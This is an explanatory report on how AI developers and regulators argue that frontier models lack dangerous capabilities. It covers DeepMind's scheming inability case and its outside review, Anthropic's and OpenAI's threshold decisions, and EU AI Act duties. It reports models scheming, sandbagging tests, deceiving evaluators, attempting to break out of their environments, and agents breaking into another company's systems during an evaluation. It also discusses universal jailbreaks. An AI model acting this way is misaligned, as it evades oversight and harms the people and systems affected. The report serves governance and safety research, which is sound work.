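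Developers also use tests of current models to argue that the next model will be safe. They look for precursor capabilities, abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this practice. Three are versions of those in the table, applied to future threats and to tests for precursors. The other four are:

- The precursors are necessary for the dangerous ability, so they cannot be missing when it appears.
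- The gap between the two is large enough for testers to notice the precursors in time, as alert thresholds also require.
- Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, including data and design as well as computing power.
- Their forecasts from this information are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think tracking may be feasible if developers have to report honestly. But nobody can yet show rigorously that precursors come first, or predict how large the gap will be. No forecaster had a track record when the two wrote, and building one may be hard if only a few generations of models come before a dangerous one.

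They want outside experts to review the justifications. They say that if a developer cannot justify an assumption, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. They also propose that regulators who rely on such tests should halt development when the justifications are inadequate, which demands much more than disclosure. They believe developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions well, so a strict regulator would have to stop a lot of work immediately. A government that found this excessive could still require developers to publish the list.

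### Routes to harm that nobody listed

Evaluators can gather evidence on some of these assumptions. A positive control shows whether their elicitation works, and an experiment can compare people's scores on a proxy with their performance on a more realistic task. The assumption that the list of threats is complete is harder to check, because any missing threats are ones the evaluators have not thought of.

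Suppose a developer lists ten routes to a certain harm and proves that a model cannot follow any of them. The tests will give the same results whether or not there is an eleventh route, however good the elicitation was on the first ten.

Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, gives reasons to expect such gaps. Developers train models on far more varied material than any person could read, so a model may make connections that specialists miss. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might recognise a biological threat that people had overlooked. Evaluators may also not test for an ability they consider implausible, and a later model may acquire it.

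A developer can reduce this problem by testing the easiest scenarios first. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that cannot help even with those is unlikely to be dangerous in others. This reasoning extends to unlisted routes only if they are harder than the listed ones. For future models, Barnett and Thiergart would also accept a robust argument that the model could not exploit any new kind of threat, though such an argument is likely to become harder to make as models improve.

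The template handles the gap differently for novel attacks. Dividing attacks into known and novel makes the list complete by definition, but testers cannot write tasks for attacks that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the developer will monitor the model after release, revise the argument if a new kind of attack appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This replaces the claim that a model cannot do something with a claim that the developer would notice and respond in time. They name two defeaters: harm could happen faster than the response, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

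Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, criticise this part of the template because it attaches evidence to the claim about novel attacks without an argument connecting the two. The criticism is fair, since a monitoring plan does not show that a model poses no risk of novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind, and they do not claim to have solved it.

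Developers decide in advance which areas to test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) names four in which the company, "based on early research", thinks severe risk may be most likely: weapons (such as biological and nuclear weapons), cybersecurity, AI research, and harmful manipulation. It also describes an exploratory approach to misalignment, in which a model has aims its developers did not intend. Concentrating on the areas where severe risk seems most likely is a sensible use of testers' time, but reassuring results there would not support a claim about any other area.

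### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published one of the few full inability arguments in May 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the outside review of April 2026, sets out its two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running.
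2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Google DeepMind supported the first with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with the model's results on proxy tasks. The argument does not require proving that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

Another advantage is that the model only has to lack one of the abilities. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness. If the two doubts are independent, she can be 99% sure that it lacks at least one. But they may well not be independent, because weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance could make both sets of results wrong. If the doubts coincided completely, her confidence would stay at 90%.

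The reviewers object to the first branch because they think a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm. They recommend arguing that the model lacks both. With the same invented figures and independent doubts, confidence in that claim would be only 81%, but the argument would no longer depend on severe harm requiring both abilities.

### The outside review

Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI governance programme, City St George's in London, and SaferAI. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

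Each reviewer first read the argument alone and noted any doubts, so that they would not all follow the first person to speak. The team then examined the argument's scope and logic, and produced its own description of the system. Two members each took one branch, listed defeaters for every step, and criticised each other's lists. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the original one. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' natural wish to confirm their own conclusion.

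The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm. In another paper, the company described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without figures like these, nobody can say which events would prove the top claim wrong.

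Google DeepMind also had not described the system its claim covered. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory and supporting software. The company mainly tested the model alone, so the results may not apply to the larger system. The argument covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

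Some premises had little support. Google DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The company's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they considered an intuitive analogy. Google DeepMind also cited two works as expert consensus for its premise about situational awareness, but one of them also describes failures that don't require such awareness.

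The reviewers found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the stealth or awareness that these tasks measure. They found only weak support for the claim that it has too little of either ability to matter in real use. They considered expressing this in likelihood ratios but decided that the probabilities they would have to supply were too subjective.

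They also praised the argument for its clear top claim and thoughtful tests, and commended Google DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. Among published justifications for releasing a frontier model, they found it unusually open about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its own defeaters. This openness let them challenge its premises, which outsiders cannot do when a company keeps them private.

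A weakness of the review is that it applied the standards for deployment decisions, although the reviewers could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the argument for such a decision or published it as exploratory research. If it was research, the missing definitions matter less. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind.

### Two software failures as counter-examples

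The reviewers challenged the premise about ordinary oversight by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Ordinary controls failed in both cases, and nobody had to act covertly to cause the damage.

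The CrowdStrike failure is the better counter-example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers' definition treats as a severe financial loss. Both cases count directly against the premise as written, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But both were accidents, and Google DeepMind's paper concerns a model that pursues its own aims, so they do not show how likely a scheming model would be to cause such harm.

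The top claim in Google DeepMind's diagram is broader than the paper's text. The claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The abstract describes the model more cautiously, as "almost certainly incapable". Google DeepMind could remove some of the objections by specifying in the claim how the harm would come about, which system it means and where people use it. The narrower claim would be easier to defend, but other ways of causing harm would need separate arguments.

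Google DeepMind had itself acknowledged several reasons to doubt the argument, including that the tests might be too specific, the human comparison groups were small, and better supporting software might reveal more ability. The company still expected the argument to hold in the near future, and applied it to immediate successors within four months. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers consider this insufficient for a decision that could lead to severe harm.

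In September 2025, Google DeepMind described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them. It now has a formal level for stealth and situational awareness in version 3.1 of its framework, published ten days before the date on the review. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* quotes the definition, under which a model reaches the level when significant undermining of human control "cannot be ruled out". It criticises the wording as vague and finds it unclear which tests would settle the matter. Still, the definition puts the burden of proof in the right place for an absence claim, because doubt alone is enough to put a model at the level.

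The team noticed many of the problems on its first reading. The reviewers say that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the argument early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. If four person-months of review is too slow for a developer's release schedule, the developer could at least get a short review of the definitions and scope before every major release, and save the longer analysis for the models that worry it most.

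### The technical file in a conformity assessment

The provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act also has to make a written case. Article 11, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, requires a technical file that demonstrates compliance "with the requirements set out in this Section". Legislators chose those requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight, so the skin-image firm has to show that its software meets each one but doesn't have to decide what belongs on the list.

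The law also sets minimum contents for the file. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file must begin with a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, version, and how it interacts with other hardware and software. The reviewers of the Gemini argument had to work out much of this themselves, and their model of the system had eleven components.

With a list fixed in advance, the provider knows when its file is complete and an assessor can see what is missing. Buhl and colleagues expect specific rules to give companies more legal certainty and regulators a more consistent way to check compliance. A safety case depends much more on the regulator's judgement, so a weak argument may sometimes pass. Even with a fixed list, the provider has to choose its own metrics and accuracy level.

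The list can also miss hazards. Suppose a patient photographs one mole, correctly learns that it is harmless, and cancels an appointment at which a doctor would have found a melanoma on her back. The software made no mistake, so this harm would not appear in any accuracy or robustness figure. The Act also requires the firm to manage risks, and the firm could warn users about this one, but only if it had thought of the hazard first. A model developer has the same difficulty with a list of threats.

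Engineers turned to safety cases partly because of such gaps. Accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question whether following design rules encouraged companies to assess safety comprehensively, according to Buhl and colleagues. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence. There is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of choices its makers made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case for its safety. The reviewers similarly argue in one of their counter-cases that Google DeepMind relied on tests of the finished model without evidence about how the company had developed and managed it.

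AI developers who borrow the safety case format from aviation lack the knowledge that made it work there. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and known failure modes. Developers of large AI models discover many of the models' abilities only after training, so they cannot derive a list of hazards from the design as an aircraft engineer can.

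A regulator could still prescribe the contents of an inability argument, as is done for the technical file. The developer would have to define the harm, describe the system, state how long the argument is meant to hold, and defend each of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions. An assessor could quickly reject an argument that left one of these out. To judge whether the list of threats is good enough, the regulator would still need people who know the subject and have tried to think of threats the developer missed.

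## Decisions when a capability could not be ruled out

A developer may find a gap in its inability argument that it can't close before the planned release. Its tests have shown neither that the model has the dangerous ability nor that it lacks it. The developer's next step depends on who carries the burden of proof. If critics have to prove that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it with the usual safeguards. If the developer has to prove that the model lacks the ability, it must strengthen those safeguards given the same test results.

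### Anthropic's required showing

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Level 2, which then covered all of Anthropic's models, included training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting it from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 required defences that could withstand persistent misuse and most attempts at theft. To keep a model at level 2, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold.

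Ruling out a capability required testing, elicitation, a forecast of later improvement, and a compelling case that Anthropic had mapped the main threats and that no untested threat carried substantial risk. Every inability argument relies on a similar assumption of completeness, which is hard to check, and a strict reader could fail almost any capable model on this requirement alone. Anthropic expected some such difficulty and warned in a footnote that there may be a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction.

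Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the evidence was good enough. If they decided to go ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Nobody outside the company had to agree, so the company itself judged whether it had met its burden of proof.

Even after Anthropic treated a model as dangerous and placed it at level 3, it still had to rule out the next capability by showing that the model was far enough below the threshold for level 4. That claim is easier to defend at first, because the level 4 capability is more advanced, but it becomes harder with each new model.

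### The compute presumption in the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, doubt also counts against the developer. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the article presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

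A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would take

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

more than three times the limit.

Under Article 52, the provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a developer whose expensive training run produced a poor model might submit the model's low benchmark scores. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk class, and its provider has to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

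The presumption of conformity helps a provider that follows harmonised standards, but the compute rule creates a presumption against the provider, and the provider has to persuade the Commission otherwise.

A developer can estimate training compute before it runs any capability tests, so it can't avoid the presumption through weak elicitation. But compute is a crude measure of danger, since a large model may be mediocre and a smaller one may be dangerous after good fine-tuning. The Commission can designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider that disagrees can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give new reasons.

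Anthropic's rule concerned specific dangerous capabilities, so it could prescribe safeguards against each. The Act's classification covers systemic risk in general and, unlike Anthropic's rule, has an outside judge.

### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic applied its rule to its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 was clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks. Some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. The model also came close to the company's cut-off in a planning trial.

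Other evidence suggested that the model fell short. Anthropic's system card, as quoted by The Stack, reports that Opus 4 made critical errors that would have prevented many actors from succeeding and that, even with extensive elicitation, it could not consistently complete some computational biology tasks.

Anthropic released Opus 4 at level 3 without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold. It wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for level 3 and was still evaluating whether the model required it. In its announcement, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found the model to be below the threshold.

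The decision was less of a test of the rule than it seems. After launching its previous model, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced one, whether or not it had found them necessary, so that it could practice running them before they became essential. The safeguards were therefore ready when the evidence on Opus 4 proved inconclusive, and Anthropic could treat the model as dangerous without a long delay. A company that had not prepared would have faced a much harder choice.

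### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic would have ruled out the ability. In one test, it made a program run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold threshold that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Experimental supporting software had more than doubled its usual result, so Anthropic's standard tools may have limited its performance.

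Since the automated tests no longer helped to rule out the ability, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff on whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software and tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its final count of staff who thought the model could meet the threshold was zero out of 16.

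Anthropic had reason to follow up with the five, since several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But it does not report going back to the 11 others, some of whom might also have misread the question. Correcting possible errors in only one direction tends to move the result that way.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* raises this concern, though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard. METR also learned that one of them never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The accurate result was therefore that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear final answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

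The answer options were an even larger problem. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who thought it was 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also thought the survey's title and wording might lead staff to understate the model's abilities, since one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

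Even a perfect question would have left uncertainty about the rest of the staff. By the same formula as for a clean series of trials, zero out of 16 in a random sample is compatible with up to 17% of the staff thinking the model had reached the threshold. The sample wasn't random, since Anthropic deliberately included people who were not the heaviest users. Including them makes sense if the threshold concerns research across the company, but people who seldom push a model to its limits may underestimate it.

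METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not agree that Anthropic's published evidence was enough to establish this. METR relied on its own evaluations and on the absence of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research during months of public use. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from those months when it made its decision in February.

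Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but it described itself as being in a "gray zone" with an unclear margin. Under the wording of its 2025 rule, this looks more like a failure to make the required showing than a success. The difference was small in practice, and the weakness of Anthropic's survey mattered less, because Anthropic provided the safeguards required past the threshold anyway. These were level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 had, and a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk from a model that pursued harmful aims of its own. Anthropic had already promised to write such a case for every frontier model more capable than its previous one, and it published this one on 10 February, a few days after the release.

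### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments.

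A model is Critical in this area if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general instruction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the August assessment was preliminary and did not yet classify Astra as Critical.

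OpenAI nevertheless immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. This response was broader than Anthropic's for Opus 4, which mainly concerned release and theft. A model that can attack computer systems could cause harm during development, before customers have access.

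By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to change its wording, and it designated Astra Critical, the first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

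It took only 25 days to establish that the capability was present, because a few successes can be enough to show that. The designation still required judgement, because the definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI's announcement describes successes against only a few. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. A company trying to avoid the designation could have argued about the word "many" for some time.

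OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks that summer and held back certain large training runs until 28 August. The capability finding was only part of the reason for these delays. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the evidence on Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

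### Proving that the safeguards work

Once a developer treats a dangerous ability as present, it has to prove that its safeguards work, which is a property of the whole product, and no longer has to prove that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI made this claim about its safeguards on the day it designated Astra Critical, stating that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release.

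Under Anthropic's own rules, such a claim for level 3 had to show that people with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to be able to *consistently* get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also had to plan how to detect and repair failures, and specify in advance what evidence would show the risk was still acceptable. If it couldn't show that the safeguards were adequate, it would restrict the model and further training, so the burden of proof stayed with the company.

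For Opus 4, Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a system's protections across many requests. It reasoned that someone trying to make a weapon would need help over a long period, so it did not aim to block every fact available elsewhere. Testers still found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic identified ways to fix them and planned to strengthen its classifiers against new ones within days or weeks. It could support the claim that universal jailbreaks were hard to find and would not work for long, which is weaker than the claim that no attack can get past the safeguards.

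OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if 8.5% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, a person who makes ten has a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore combines refusals with classifiers and later detection of misuse. If a classifier caught 95% of the requests that got past the refusals, about 0.4% of all attempts would succeed. But if the same trick got past both the refusals and the classifier, the classifier would add nothing, so the developer also has to test the layers together.

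OpenAI separately tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. In simulated tests with very hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. The announcement does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on how often Astra might try.

The harm from a safeguard failure depends on what the model can do, so a developer cannot judge safeguards by their failure rate alone. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards. The first test indicates how much harm could result if someone got around the safeguards or stole the model, and the second indicates how easily someone could get dangerous help from the product as released.

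They illustrated this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to knowledge questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
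| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

A knowledge test alone would not separate GPT-4o from o1, and a refusal test alone would not separate o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The difference in knowledge between o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro would matter if someone stole them, since a thief could train the refusals away. Bowen and colleagues set their limits at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, but call these arbitrary and do not present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation. Compliance also doesn't show that the answers were correct.

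When a developer could not rule out a capability, the first of the two tests is inconclusive, so more depends on the second. The developer also has to decide how strong the safeguards must be without knowing how dangerous the model is. The developer can assume the worst within the level it is preparing for, but this is safe only if the model is below the next threshold.

The developer also has some influence over what counts as adequate protection. In the month it activated level 3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to a model's parameters. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it allowed the company to claim to have met the standard without protecting the model from some of the people best placed to steal it.

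For automated research, the replacement argument still depends partly on limits to the model's abilities. Anthropic wrote its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 because it could not confidently measure those limits. The report argues partly from behavioural tests that found no dangerous, coherent aims. These tests would mean little if the model could deceive the testers, so another of the report's main claims is that the model cannot undermine the assessment. Anthropic supports that claim partly with the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

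### The zone of ambiguity

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after publishing that report, Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version. It explained that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and called the range between a clearly safe model and a clearly dangerous one a "zone of ambiguity". It had responded to this ambiguity by adding safeguards, as its rule required. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and a company that can say only that it could not rule out a capability has a weak case for asking competitors to accept expensive restrictions.

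Anthropic gave two further reasons for the rewrite: governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and the company doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited the think tank RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

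The new version depends more on written argument and publication. Besides Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and grades its own progress towards them. Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The company kept its level 3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, which had proved affordable.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the policy no longer has a gate a model must pass before release. He says the earlier safety levels forced Anthropic either to keep its promises, even to its later disadvantage, or to admit that it hadn't. In his view, a company that only has to make a strong argument, and decides for itself what counts as strong, can always convince itself if a release matters enough.

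Mowshowitz also reports Peter Wildeford's argument that voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic, while leading the field, does not follow the rules it recommends to everyone. He reports a second argument, from the commenter aysja, that the experiment has also failed if Anthropic does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause. Mowshowitz considers this a graceful failure because Anthropic noticed it. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the new version, believes it still pushes the company to reduce risks and helps build agreement about them.

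The critics are right that uncertainty has weaker consequences than before. Under the old rule, two people who disagreed about a model's abilities could still agree that the matter was unsettled, and that was enough to require stronger safeguards. Now they have to agree on whether Anthropic's argument is good enough. But Anthropic was already struggling to apply the old rule with Opus 4.6, when it declared that the model lacked an ability based largely on the opinions of 16 people. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz himself (writing as thezvi) thought releasing the model at level 3 was correct, but that the process behind the decision was breaking down.

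Under the old policy, Anthropic had also lowered a limit used in trials of whether Opus 4.6 helped experts with virology. An average number of critical failures below the limit would signal concern, and Anthropic lowered the limit from 4.5 to 1.8 out of 18. It said the lower figure better represented the obstacles people would face in practice. The change did not affect Opus 4.6, but the later Claude Mythos Preview's reported average of 4.3 would have fallen below the old limit and not the new one. The new limit may be better, but it made the dangerous capability easier to rule out.

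Later amendments answer some of the criticism. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development even when the policy did not require it. It also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Outside review is worth more when the company can't suppress it. METR's review was part of a pilot in which Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Anthropic did not do so and requested no redactions. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact a review but not block its publication.

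### False alarms and false clearances

The burden of proof determines which mistake happens more often. A developer that has to prove its model lacks a dangerous capability will sometimes put strong safeguards on a harmless model (a false alarm). If others have to prove that the model is dangerous, the developer will sometimes release a dangerous model without those safeguards (a false clearance).

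A simple calculation shows when precaution is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, L the expected harm if it does and has no extra safeguards, s the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. Adding them is worthwhile if q × s × L is greater than C, or

q > C / (s × L).

If the harm L would be a hundred times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, the developer should add them whenever q is above 2%. A survey that shows only that q is below 50% isn't enough to make this decision. These figures are invented, and nobody knows L for a new kind of danger, but a developer that releases a model without the safeguards is implicitly assuming values for all four quantities.

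Anthropic's classifiers sometimes raise false alarms that block legitimate scientific questions, and they need extra computing power. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop work that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity, and that defenders would face more friction than it ultimately wanted. Defenders who can't use the model may leave flaws unfixed for attackers to exploit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

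Most of these drawbacks are reversible. A company can loosen a classifier, as Anthropic planned to do if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, and give vetted users wider access in the meantime. If a developer wrongly clears a model, the mistake may be impossible to correct once someone has stolen the model or used it to do serious harm. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer when good safeguards are available and their drawbacks are moderate, as they were for Opus 4.

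The calculation changes at higher levels if no adequate safeguard exists, because the only precaution is then to stop, and C includes losing the product and perhaps the company's position. If competitors would soon release similar models anyway, one company's pause would prevent little of the harm, so s is also small. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's warning that such a pause could make the world less safe if less careful developers moved ahead. The argument is coherent, but every developer in a race can make it, and together they could then release models that none of them would have released alone. It is therefore a better argument for rules that bind all developers than for exempting one of them.

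### OpenAI's proposals of late 2026

OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August 2026 but does not appear to have published a finished version by the beginning of December. It has described parts of its new practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which reported in November that the company now writes safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. It had held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

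This spreads the burden of proof over the model's whole development. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and believes frontier training should run without live internet access. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. As people gain access to the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product.

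OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026). Companies would have to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set capability limit. Altman and Brockman suggest defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is calculated from cross-entropy loss, which Anthropic once considered using for its safety buffer.

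Like the AI Act's compute limit, a perplexity limit would impose duties on a developer before anyone had demonstrated a dangerous ability. Perplexity is more closely related to performance than compute is, but it has similar blind spots. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

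For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. A developer would then have to prove that its monitoring works, whether or not it could prove that the model lacked a particular ability. Altman and Brockman do not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have, so it is unclear who would judge the proof.

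## Evidence gathered after release

Before release, testers choose every input. Afterwards, the skin-image software is used on patients its developer never sampled, and people ask a general-purpose model for things no tester thought of. This use gives the provider more right and wrong answers to count, which can strengthen or weaken a property claim. It can also prove an absence claim false, but it rarely gives much reason to believe one.

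### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether it still meets requirements such as accuracy and robustness. Much of this data has to come from deployers, so the skin-image firm would probably ask its clinics for their laboratory results. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, only three months before the requirements take effect for the uses in Annex III.

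The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities. Under *Article 73*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, it must do so as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If the skin software counts as a medical device, the AI Act requires the firm to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because medical-device law has its own reporting rules.

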